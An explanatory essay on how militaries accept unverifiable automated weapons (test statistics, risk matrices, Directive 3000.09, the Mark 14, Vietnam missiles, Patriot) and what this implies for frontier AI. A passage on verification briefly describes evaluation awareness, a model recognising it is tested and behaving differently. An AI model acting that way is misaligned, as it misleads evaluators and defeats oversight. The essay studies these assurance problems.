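# What military reliance on brittle automation teaches about deploying frontier AI that cannot be verified

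## What does it mean to rely on a system that cannot be verified?

Armed forces have used automated systems in combat for decades. Air-defence batteries track and engage incoming missiles faster than a crew could, guidance computers steer weapons after launch, and radio equipment helps distinguish friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Engineers could not prove beforehand that any of these systems would never fail dangerously. Commanders fielded them anyway because going without them was also risky, and the services developed tests, restrictions and procedures to manage the failures that engineers could not rule out. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the agents built on them, face a similar decision. They release models that may fail in ways nobody has found yet, and their rivals are doing the same.

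A system is unverifiable when no available test, proof or inspection can rule out serious failure before use. The word describes the evidence, so an unverifiable system may still be excellent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the example of Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly kept to a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Only long service by very many copies of the switch could establish such a record.

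Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in how a system will behave. Relying on a system that cannot be verified means acting without enough assurance to fully support the claim one would like to make about it, and somebody has to decide how large a shortfall is tolerable.

### Brittleness

A brittle system performs well in the conditions its makers built or tested it for and fails sharply outside them. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described a US Air Force experiment that showed this. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) reports that an experimental target-recognition program first received one sensor's slanting views of a single surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right perhaps 25% of the time, but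 its confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. His figures are rounded and come from one officer's spoken account, so they are more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator quoted in the article, traces such failures to training data with too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Makers of driverless cars can photograph more pedestrians, but armed forces may have many overhead images of a rival's missiles and very few from other angles.

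Recent image models show a gentler decline than that, at least on public benchmarks. *CNS-Bench* (2025) measured how accuracy changes as an alteration to an image grows step by step. ConvNeXt-tiny, a compact classifier, fell from 92% with no alteration to 77% at the strongest setting. A large version of CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, fell from 87% to 82%. Both had lost at most one percentage point when the alteration reached 1 on a scale that ran to 2.5, so a tester who stopped there would have had little warning of the larger drop that followed.

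### Verification, validation and operational testing

Verification means checking whether engineers built a system to its specification, and validation means checking whether that specification was right for the job. Developers run their own engineering tests, whereas in operational testing ordinary users try the system in realistic conditions. Under Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) expects all of this for autonomous weapons.

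Suppose the specification for the missile recogniser had asked for 90% accuracy on single missiles at an oblique angle. The program might have passed verification honestly. It would still have failed validation, because a commander needs to find missiles from whichever sensor happens to be overhead. Operational testing could have exposed the gap, provided that somebody thought to change the sensor. (Usage varies: for Littlewood and Strigini, validation means gaining confidence that a system has met its stated dependability goal.)

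One successful demonstration is little evidence that a system will work reliably in other conditions. The Pentagon has long graded the maturity of new equipment on a nine-step scale of technology readiness levels. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, note that an AI model could reach level 7, a working prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose a criterion of "justified confidence", which requires evidence across many scenarios and an understanding of how the system fails. They concede that complete confidence is impossible.

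### What a clean test record supports

A clean test record can only put an upper bound on a system's failure rate. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who report complication rates of zero. Three hundred clean trials therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 1%. The true rate could be one in 150, one in 150 000, or zero.

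Some requirements are far stricter than 1%. Civil aviation allows fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Supporting that rate by testing alone, with the same 95% confidence, would take about three billion failure-free hours, which is roughly 342,000 years for one copy of the system or 34 years for 10,000 copies running in parallel.

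Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA's Langley Research Center, reached the same conclusion by a slightly different route in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The wait was about 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies tested at once. They then examined the ways engineers had hoped to avoid this problem.

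One approach was to extrapolate from testing. Programmers repeatedly test the software and fix the bugs they find, and a statistical model projects how its reliability will improve. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to data from an earlier experiment. For one program, the model projected that reliability would reach the required level after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns at much lower levels of reliability, in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the system's estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Returns diminish because testing finds the faults that cause failures often early on, and the remaining faults rarely cause any.

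The other hope was redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and a voting mechanism takes the majority answer. Such a system fails only when at least two versions fail together. If the versions fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply, so the chance of this is tiny. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than independence would predict. This is partly because some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one version to fail is more likely to cause another to fail. The same doubt applies to using one AI model to check another, especially when both have learned from similar data.

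Littlewood and Strigini also argue that an observer who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failure, and knows nothing else about it, should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. A developer's good record helps less than one might expect. If an observer starts from ignorance and sees ten successes in ten projects, the probability that the eleventh will succeed is 11/12, leaving a one-in-twelve chance of failure.

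Testing can still support more modest reliability claims. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 hours, a system needs 30,000 hours of operation without a failure, which ten copies could complete in about four months. Military requirements are often closer to this level than to airliner standards. Littlewood and Strigini observe that armed forces often accept lower safety requirements than civil operators of similar systems, because protection from the enemy depends on sophisticated technology, while protection from the system's own faults favours simple, conservative designs. A force that insisted on airliner standards might lose fewer aircraft to software faults but more to the enemy.

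Computing has also become cheap. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject after 18 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accepted that simulation now allows much longer tests. Their basic message stood, because one can still doubt whether the simulated tests are realistic and whether the procedure that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted. Frontier AI developers can put millions of questions to a model in parallel, so the number of trials is seldom their tightest constraint. It is harder to choose trials that resemble real use and to judge the answers correctly.

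When the evidence cannot show that a system meets its requirement, an operator can deploy it with limited confidence, decline to deploy it, or openly set a lower requirement. Littlewood and Strigini preferred an open decision about acceptable risk to one based on claims that the technical evidence cannot prove.

### Why war breaks the assumptions

The 3/n bound holds only if the trials are independent, the chance of failure is the same in use as in testing, and nobody is choosing inputs to cause a failure. Combat makes all three conditions harder to meet.

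A thousand trials on one range, in one season, against the same few targets may provide little more information than a handful, because the trials are not really independent. Failures in use also cluster, because weapons of one type carry the same software. A jamming signal or an unfamiliar background that defeats one can defeat all of them on the same day.

Conditions in use also drift away from test conditions. Littlewood and Strigini warned that test cases must be statistically representative of operational inputs, and that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Military testers have to guess where a system will be used next, against whom, and in what improvised ways. The system itself changes too. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) describes platforms that armed forces buy over decades and AI models that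 must change within days or hours. Strictly, each change calls for new evidence, because a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes.

Risk estimates are least reliable when a system faces an adversary. A flaw that affects one input in a billion is a one-in-a-billion risk when inputs occur naturally, but if an opponent is looking for that input, the risk depends on how likely he is to find it, and he can reuse it once he does. For this reason, Sofia and colleagues argue that technology with a good civilian record still needs testing under contested conditions, which its civilian developers never set out to anticipate. Testers do play the enemy, but they can only try attacks they think of.

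### Why frontier models count as unverifiable

A flight-control program receives a known set of signals at a known rate, but a frontier model accepts almost any text, and often images, files and the output of other software. An agent built on such a model also changes its later inputs through its own actions. Testers therefore can't define the full range of inputs well enough to draw a fair sample, and a bound on the failure rate in testing may not hold in use. Even with a fair sample, three million trials without a failure would support a failure rate below one in a million, and a service that answered a billion requests a day at that rate could still fail a thousand times daily.

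Verification also needs a specification, and nobody has a complete one for a general-purpose assistant. No procedure can check every possible output against an aim like "Follow the user's intent without causing harm." Browne and Bailey describe the same problem in much narrower military systems. They write that judging whether an AI system is sufficiently aligned with its commanders' goals is partly normative, and that complete assurance of this alignment is arguably impossible in an open-ended environment.

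Formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a design satisfies its specification, cannot fully replace testing. A proof covers a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and Littlewood and Strigini stressed that this description may not match the world. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, added that proof is tractable only for systems whose designers made them suitable for it. Frontier models are not designed this way, because training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the outputs improve, and no engineer specifies the reasoning that results. Browne and Bailey note that techniques for proving certain limited properties of AI systems are improving, but a property such as stable output under small changes to an image is much narrower than "this agent will not misuse its access".

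The remaining way to verify a system is to inspect it. An engineer can read the code of ordinary software, but Browne and Bailey write that tracing how an input leads to an output in a large neural network can be functionally impossible. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's internal activity represents, has partly explained some models. A partial explanation can reveal a defect, but it cannot rule out defects in the part that remains unexplained. Behavioural tests have a further weakness called evaluation awareness. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, in which case even a test that perfectly replicated real conditions would give misleading results.

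All of this describes current methods. It could change with a better theory of what networks learn, or with networks designed so that their behavior can be proved.

### Likelihood, severity and recovery

People arguing about unverifiable systems often fail to distinguish how likely a failure is, how much harm it would do, and whether anyone would notice it in time to undo it. The same system can rate high on one of these and low on another. A model that drafts reports may make mistakes every day but do little harm, because a reader catches and corrects them. A missile system may very rarely fire at the wrong aircraft, but the launch cannot be undone.

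Testing mainly measures how likely a failure is. Designers can often do more about its severity, by building the system so that no single component has to be nearly perfect. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft guidance for the British nuclear industry under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed better protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

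In the Air Force experiment, Simpson considered the difficulty of noticing errors more serious than the errors themselves. An operator is more likely to act on the output of a program that is wrong three times in four if it reports 90% confidence than if it reports low confidence. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) shows that this difficulty persists in current image classifiers, whose confident predictions are commonly accepted without review. The standard confidence score reduces everything the network has computed about an image to one number. In the classifier the paper analyses, small changes along 767 of 768 internal dimensions barely change that number. The paper's method adds a check on whether the image resembles others of its predicted class, and it matched or improved the detection of errors in 382 of 385 test conditions. The improvements were often small, at 0.42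 and 0.08 of a percentage point in a controlled comparison of two versions of one model. Better warning is therefore possible, but an operator still cannot assume that a prediction is correct because no warning appears.

The military record can be used to test claims about how institutions act on incomplete assurance. It includes cases where officials accepted a known hazard, where combat results fell short of trial results, where limits on use held or failed, and where a disaster did or did not change practice. It can also show whether fear of a rival led governments to field equipment that their own testers distrusted. It cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for frontier models, because nearly all of the older systems did one narrow job and none handled anything like the same range of inputs. The record is also incomplete, because armed forces investigate only the failures they detect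 and classify many of the findings. Errors that were mistaken for the ordinary confusion of war are largely missing.

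## How do militaries decide that a weapon is reliable enough?

A new American weapon normally has to pass several reviews before troops use it in combat, and none of them requires proof that it is safe. Testers gather evidence, safety engineers rate the hazards they have found, and lawyers check the weapon against the law of war. A named official then decides whether to accept the remaining danger. These stages overlap and faster routes exist, but most large programmes follow roughly this path.

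### From requirement to fielding

A military service first sets a requirement that states what the weapon must do, preferably in figures such as range or hours between breakdowns. The contractor and the programme office then run developmental tests under closely controlled conditions to learn why a part fails as well as whether it does. Later, a test organisation outside the programme office runs operational tests in which ordinary troops use the weapon, usually against a simulated enemy.

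The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) heads the Pentagon office that judges these tests independently of the programmes. For major programmes, DOT&E approves the test plan and later reports whether the testing was adequate, whether troops could do their mission with the weapon, and whether they could keep it working. By law, a major programme cannot move beyond low-rate production until operational testing is complete and DOT&E has reported. But the Pentagon can still buy a weapon that DOT&E has judged ineffective.

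The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has pressed for testers to join programmes earlier. In December 2025, it made 13 recommendations on weapons testing, including that testers help plan each purchase, that testing be repeated as a design develops, and that users give continual advice. The Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), GAO warned in June 2026 that faster fielding could outpace the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), whose staff had already been cut by the Pentagon.

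Lawyers separately review whether a treaty prohibits the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can direct it at military targets. The last question depends partly on test results, since a lawyer cannot judge whether a weapon can tell tanks from buses without knowing how often it confuses them. The official responsible for the programme then weighs the reports against cost, schedule and military need, and decides whether to field the weapon.

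### The risk matrix

Safety engineers work from MIL-STD-882E, a standard the Department of Defense published as *System Safety* (2012). The U.S. Air Force (2026) still cites it in safety rules issued in May. The standard defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". This definition sets no maximum level of danger, so a risk counts as acceptable once someone of the right rank accepts it.

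Engineers first list the hazards and rate the severity of the mishap each could cause. A catastrophic mishap could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability, put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. Marginal and negligible mishaps involve minor injuries and smaller losses. Engineers then estimate how likely each mishap is over the life of one item or across the whole fleet, and read the risk level from a matrix of severity and likelihood.

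| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A separate Pentagon instruction determines who may accept each level of risk. A programme manager can accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go to the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and high risks go to the acquisition executive, the service's most senior buying official. For serious and high risks, a representative of the troops who will use the weapon must also formally agree.

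No hazard that could kill someone can be rated low risk. Even if engineers think it improbable, which generally means less than one chance in a million, the matrix rates it as medium risk, and a manager must accept that risk. Only eliminating the hazard avoids this rating, and the standard doesn't count training or warnings as elimination.

Officials must accept a risk before they expose anyone to it, so a test may need its own acceptance decision long before fielding. A briefing hosted by NDIA, an American defence industry association, links this rule to the removal of the term "residual risk" from the standard. The term suggested that officials dealt with leftover risk once, at the end. Under the current standard, they may accept risk several times, and must do so again if field experience shows that a hazard is worse than they thought.

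### A worked example

Suppose an automated interceptor battery defends an air base against missiles. The hazard is that its software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile and fires. People could die, so the severity is catastrophic.

Suppose also that each battery tracks 1,000 friendly aircraft a year for 20 years, and that engineers put the chance of a wrongful shot at one in 100 million per aircraft. Over 20,000 aircraft, the lifetime chance of a mishap is about one in 5,000. In the standard's example figures, "remote" covers lifetime probabilities from one in a thousand down to one in a million, so the risk is classed as serious and the decision belongs to the programme executive officer. If the true chance per aircraft were ten times higher, the lifetime probability would be about one in 500, which counts as "occasional". The risk would then be classed as high, and the decision would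 belong to the acquisition executive.

Testing alone could not settle which official should sign. If a system tracked 30,000 friendly aircraft without an error, the 3/n rule would show only that its error rate is probably below one in 10,000. At one in 10,000, a battery could be expected to fire on two friendly aircraft during its life. Showing that the rate is probably below one in 100 million would take 300 million trials without an error.

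Engineers would therefore have to calculate the smaller figure from the failure rates of separate components. They might estimate that the classifier errs once in 10,000 aircraft, and that a separate check of the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) reply, a coded radio signal that marks it as friendly, also fails once in 10,000. Multiplying these rates gives a combined chance of one in 100 million, but only if the two failures are independent. If the IFF check failed in one of every hundred cases where the classifier was wrong, perhaps because heavy radio traffic had disrupted both, the combined chance would be one in a million per aircraft. The lifetime chance would then be about one in 50, and the risk would be high.

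The matrix result also depends on whether engineers count one battery or all of them. At the original estimate, a fleet of 500 batteries would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one wrongful shot over 20 years. A senior officer might reasonably accept that risk if the batteries were expected to save many aircraft from missile attack. But the decision would rest on an estimate, and no one could tell from the signed form whether that estimate was good.

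Before anyone signs, the engineers must try to reduce the risk, starting with the most effective measures. They could remove the hazard by dropping the mode in which the battery fires without an operator's approval. Failing that, they could change the design to make the mishap rarer or less severe, or add an interlock that blocks the shot when an aircraft gives a friendly reply. Warnings to the crew come next, and procedures and training come last. For hazards that could kill, programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone.

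### How the standard treats software

Under the standard, engineers assess how much control the software has over something dangerous and how severe the result could be. These determine the "level of rigour", meaning how deeply they must analyse and test the software. The standard does not rely on a failure probability for each software function, because software does not wear out like a bearing and its past failures in one role are a poor guide to its failures in another.

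The interceptor's firing software would fall in the most demanding class. Engineers would have to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, then run in-depth safety-specific tests. If they did not finish this work, they would have to record the software's contribution to the risk as high.

This gives managers a reason to do the work, but it measures effort rather than reliability. It also suits ordinary code better than neural networks, because engineers cannot tell from a trained classifier's code which aircraft it will misidentify.

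In a 2024 briefing, DeLuca reported that a technical working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard. The briefing also described plans for a successor, MIL-STD-882F. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk* (2021), a thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a different matrix. Analysts identify unsafe control actions, such as firing when the target is friendly, and the losses each could lead to. They then rate how effective the protections are instead of estimating a probability. This avoids inventing a probability of software failure, but someone still has to judge whether the protections will work.

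### Directive 3000.09

The current public text of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets further rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once activated. Designers must leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

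The directive requires verification, validation and realistic testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work against an enemy who adapts to it, stay within limits of time and area, and resist failure. Testers must also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. The directive leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to the under secretary for research and engineering rather than setting them itself, and it calls for evidence in proportion to the harm a mistaken attack could do.

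Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing.

Testing continues after the first operational tests. When engineers change the software, they must check that the change has not weakened critical safety features. If the change creates a new operating state, such as a new mode of engagement, DOT&E can order tests of that state, and changes to how the weapon moves between states may require retesting the whole system. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more testing. For weapons that use AI, testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. This makes bad behaviour easier to correct, but each correction may need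 testing too.

Some weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design and the test plans. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials check the test results, the training, the monitoring arrangements and the completed legal review. An approved weapon may have to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, its targets or the expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

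Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. They include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and supervised defensive systems that fire at objects rather than people to stop a sudden or massed attack on a base or crewed vehicle. The interceptor in the example would probably be exempt if an operator supervised it, although it could still kill a friendly pilot. Exempt weapons must still go through testing and legal review.

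The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause covers only the review requirements, so on paper the testing rules still apply. LawAI, a legal research group, lists a provision on autonomous weapons waivers among the notable AI measures that Congress included in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026.

The directive also does not cover cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. A frontier model that breaks into an enemy network on its own would fall outside it, and a model that suggests targets to a planning staff might too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

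### Critics and defenders

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, considers the directive too weak. It argues that "appropriate" human judgement has no fixed meaning and could permit much less than the "meaningful human control" it wants the law to require. It also criticises the waiver, because officials are likely to face the most pressure to skip a review when they have the least time to think about the consequences.

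The US government has defended the flexible wording at United Nations talks, arguing that the right amount of human involvement differs between weapons, and even between functions of the same weapon. A crew facing a salvo of missiles may protect more people by letting the system fire on its own than by approving each shot. Defenders add that senior review supplements ordinary testing and legal review.

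Defenders of a flexible standard have a good case against a single rule for every weapon. But the strictness of a flexible standard depends on the officials who apply it, and outsiders cannot judge how strict they have been because the Pentagon does not publish the reviews. Tan (2026) takes a middle position in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, arguing that the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means is a serious gap, but that the definitions should be updated rather than replaced.

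### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, as part of a push to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions about the change. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including attacks that follow bad recommendations from AI software, and how it would protect civilians in host countries. He also asked whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff assigned to study civilian harm.

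Two of his questions concerned deliberate manipulation. If an American weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might close its bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy would have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. A test programme that measured only accidental errors would miss this risk.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. No revised directive appears to have been published by early December 2026, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the rules. A Senate bill would write criteria for review and testing into law. The directive is easier to change than a law, because a deputy secretary approved it and the Pentagon can reissue it without a vote in Congress.

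*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised in April without announcing it. In the guidance, the Pentagon expects a shift from systems in which a person initiates each action to ones in which AI initiates actions and a person monitors them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

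### Are officials following the rules?

For a review published on 14 October 2026, GAO surveyed officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's six "responsible AI" tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

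The first of these results is not necessarily bad news, since teams are supposed to look for risks. The uncertainty about monitoring is more troubling, because testing before deployment cannot cover every later change in conditions. Still, ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. The tenets come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the department had signalled that teams should follow them but had never made them a formal instruction.

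The Pentagon office that promotes the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office's working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were still incomplete in April 2026. Directive 3000.09 requires the three reviewing officials to verify that the use of an autonomous weapon with AI will be consistent with that plan before the weapon can be fielded.

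ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026) reports that the Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to fill the staffing gaps and give the council a charter. It had done neither by 22 October, and officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to decide which of its organisations handle which AI duties. Representative Don Bacon had made a similar complaint at a hearing in May 2025, saying that the department has plenty of senior officials but often too little clarity about who is responsible for what. The risk matrix avoids that problem by naming an official for every level of risk, but the tenets have no equivalent.

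### The British approach

Britain also assigns responsibility to named people, but they must justify their decisions differently. British defence programmes normally need a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They must also reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", that is, until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under MIL-STD-882E, programmes should reduce risk to the lowest acceptable level within limits of cost, schedule and performance. The British test demands more justification from whoever wants to stop reducing risk, but neither approach produces evidence that testing cannot supply.

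In 2024, the Ministry of Defence published an AI policy called *Dependable AI*, or JSP 936. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that each of its component organisations then nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These officers must ensure that their organisation has processes to show it has considered the ministry's ethical principles, and a way to refer difficult cases upward. Their role is broader than signing for one hazard, and the ministry says the work has only begun. The report is the ministry's account of its own progress, whereas an outside auditor found the American shortcomings.

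## How far do weapons fall short of their test results in combat?

A signed risk form or a safety case is only as good as the evidence behind it, and much of that evidence comes from tests. Combat occasionally shows how well those tests predicted a weapon's performance. The comparison is rarely straightforward, because the people who built or fired the weapon have often counted its successes themselves, and some military services ran too few realistic tests to have a firm figure for comparison.

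### The Mark 14 torpedo, 1942–43

The US Navy entered the Second World War with a submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, that it had almost never fired with a live warhead. Torpedoes were expensive, so crews practised with dummy heads in peacetime. The Mark 14's secret magnetic exploder was designed to detonate the warhead under a ship's keel rather than against its side. In 1926, the Navy fired two live torpedoes with this exploder at an old submarine. One sank the target and the other passed beneath it without exploding.

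Captains soon reported that Mark 14 torpedoes ran under their targets, exploded too early, or hit a hull without exploding. The Bureau of Ordnance, which had developed the torpedo, tended to blame the crews. In June 1942, Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Western Australia, had his crews fire torpedoes through a fishing net, and the holes showed that they ran about 11 feet too deep. Testing had missed this because the dummy heads weighed less than live warheads, and the instrument that engineers used to check depth had much the same error as the torpedo.

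Once the Navy corrected the depth, more torpedoes passed close enough to a hull to trigger the magnetic exploder, and many went off early. In June 1943, Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered his submarines to disconnect it. Captains then depended on the contact exploder, which failed most often on square hits, the best shots, because the impact jammed the firing pin before it could set off the charge. That July, the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at one large Japanese ship, and most of them hit without exploding. When the Navy dropped test warheads from a crane onto steel plate, about seven in ten failed on square impacts. Lighter firing pins solved the problem that autumn, nearly two years after the United States entered the war.

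No one now disputes these faults, because the fleet's experiments were simple and anyone could repeat them. The Navy could have run them in peacetime.

### Missiles over Vietnam, 1965–68

American fighters over North Vietnam carried the radar-guided Sparrow and the heat-seeking Sidewinder. Retrospective accounts put the missiles' kill rate in pre-war testing at roughly two in three. In combat, they scored about one kill for every ten firing attempts, according to Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969), known as the Ault report. Navy and Air Force pilots had fired almost 600 missiles between June 1965 and September 1968. American pilots were shooting down two enemy aircraft for each one they lost, compared with ten for one in Korea, according to the defence website War on the Rocks.

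The Navy and Air Force had already studied the problem several times. Each study examined one part of it, such as test firings, training or the record of a particular ship, and many of the recommendations recurred. Ault's team instead examined every stage of the missile's life. They asked whether industry built it to specification, depots delivered it in good condition, ships and squadrons prepared it properly, aircrews understood it, and repair shops returned it in working order. They identified just over 200 problems.

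Modest losses at each stage can compound into a very poor result. If a missile had to get through five independent stages, with a 63% chance of success at each, only about one attempt in ten would succeed. A test that starts with a carefully prepared missile and an expert crew measures only some of those stages.

The Sparrow's designers had also expected bombers flying steadily at altitude, but American pilots met small fighters that turned hard. The pilots usually had to identify an aircraft by eye before firing, which brought them closer than the designers had intended. During the three months that Ault's team was at work, the Navy fired 12 more Sparrows in combat without a kill, and Sidewinders made both kills in that period.

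The report led the Navy to create its Fighter Weapons School, known as TOPGUN. In the last years of the war, the Navy's ratio of kills to losses rose to about 12 to 1. The missiles had also improved, so training does not explain the whole rise, but the rise suggests that crews accounted for much of the shortfall.

### Patriot against Scuds, 1991

The Army adapted Patriot, originally an anti-aircraft system, to intercept short-range ballistic missiles. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992) reports that the Army called its engineering tests of the new PAC-2 interceptor against missile targets completely successful. In the Gulf War, Patriot faced the al-Hussein, a longer-range Iraqi version of the Soviet Scud. The al-Hussein flew at 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second, according to *Operation Desert Storm*, GAO's testimony to Congress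 (Davis, 1992). Patriot's designers had planned for Soviet missiles that flew at 5,200 to 5,900 feet per second. The al-Hussein also tended to break up as it re-entered the atmosphere, so its warhead fell ahead of debris that acted as decoys.

Official claims of the Patriot missile's success in the Gulf War fell for more than a year. During the war, President George H. W. Bush claimed 41 interceptions in 42 engagements, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992). The Army's later figures fell from 96% in March 1991 to 69% that May and 59% in April 1992, according to *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (1999). That paper is by Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, who were members of a panel that the American Physical Society had appointed to examine the dispute.

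The 59% is a share of about 44 engagements, where an engagement means all the Patriots fired at one Scud. It counts both warheads that Patriot destroyed and Scuds it supposedly knocked off course. The Army had high confidence that Patriot had destroyed the warhead in only 25% of engagements, or about 11. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence, such as Patriot fragments in a recovered Scud, for about 9%, or four engagements. The evidence for another 16% was weaker and might show only that a Patriot had come close.

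Much of the inflation came from how the Army scored engagements. Patriot's computer signalled a "probable kill" when an interceptor exploded near the point where the computer expected the target to be. *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, from the House Committee on Government Operations, explains that the fuse could go off at up to six times the required distance and still produce that signal. At least 45% of the 158 Patriots launched in the war were fired at debris or false targets. The Army also counted a lack of ground damage as evidence of a kill, although some units had not searched for any damage. One engineer spent 24 days examining impact sites in Saudi Arabia, often after troops had filled in the craters, and his report covered only a third of the engagements there. Davis found several cases in which crews claimed to have destroyed more warheads than there were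 missiles.

The sharpest challenge came from Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who studied television footage of the engagements. Postol (1992) told Congress that he had video of roughly 30% of them, and he and his colleague George Lewis later collected more. At 30 frames a second, a Scud at high altitude moved about 70 metres between frames. Patriot's warhead was lethal only within 5 to 10 metres, so the footage could not confirm a hit. Postol and Lewis argued that it could still show a large miss, because a flat image can make the distance between two objects look shorter than it is, but not longer. They called an attempt a clear miss only if the explosion appeared at least three times as far from the warhead as the Scud moved between frames, or about 200 metres at that speed.

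By this method, 24 of 32 interception attempts were clear misses. When the explosion hid the warhead, Postol and Lewis relied on later signs, such as a bright flash on the ground. Of the 29 engagements they scored, they judged 28 to be failures and left one undecided. They found no case of a destroyed warhead.

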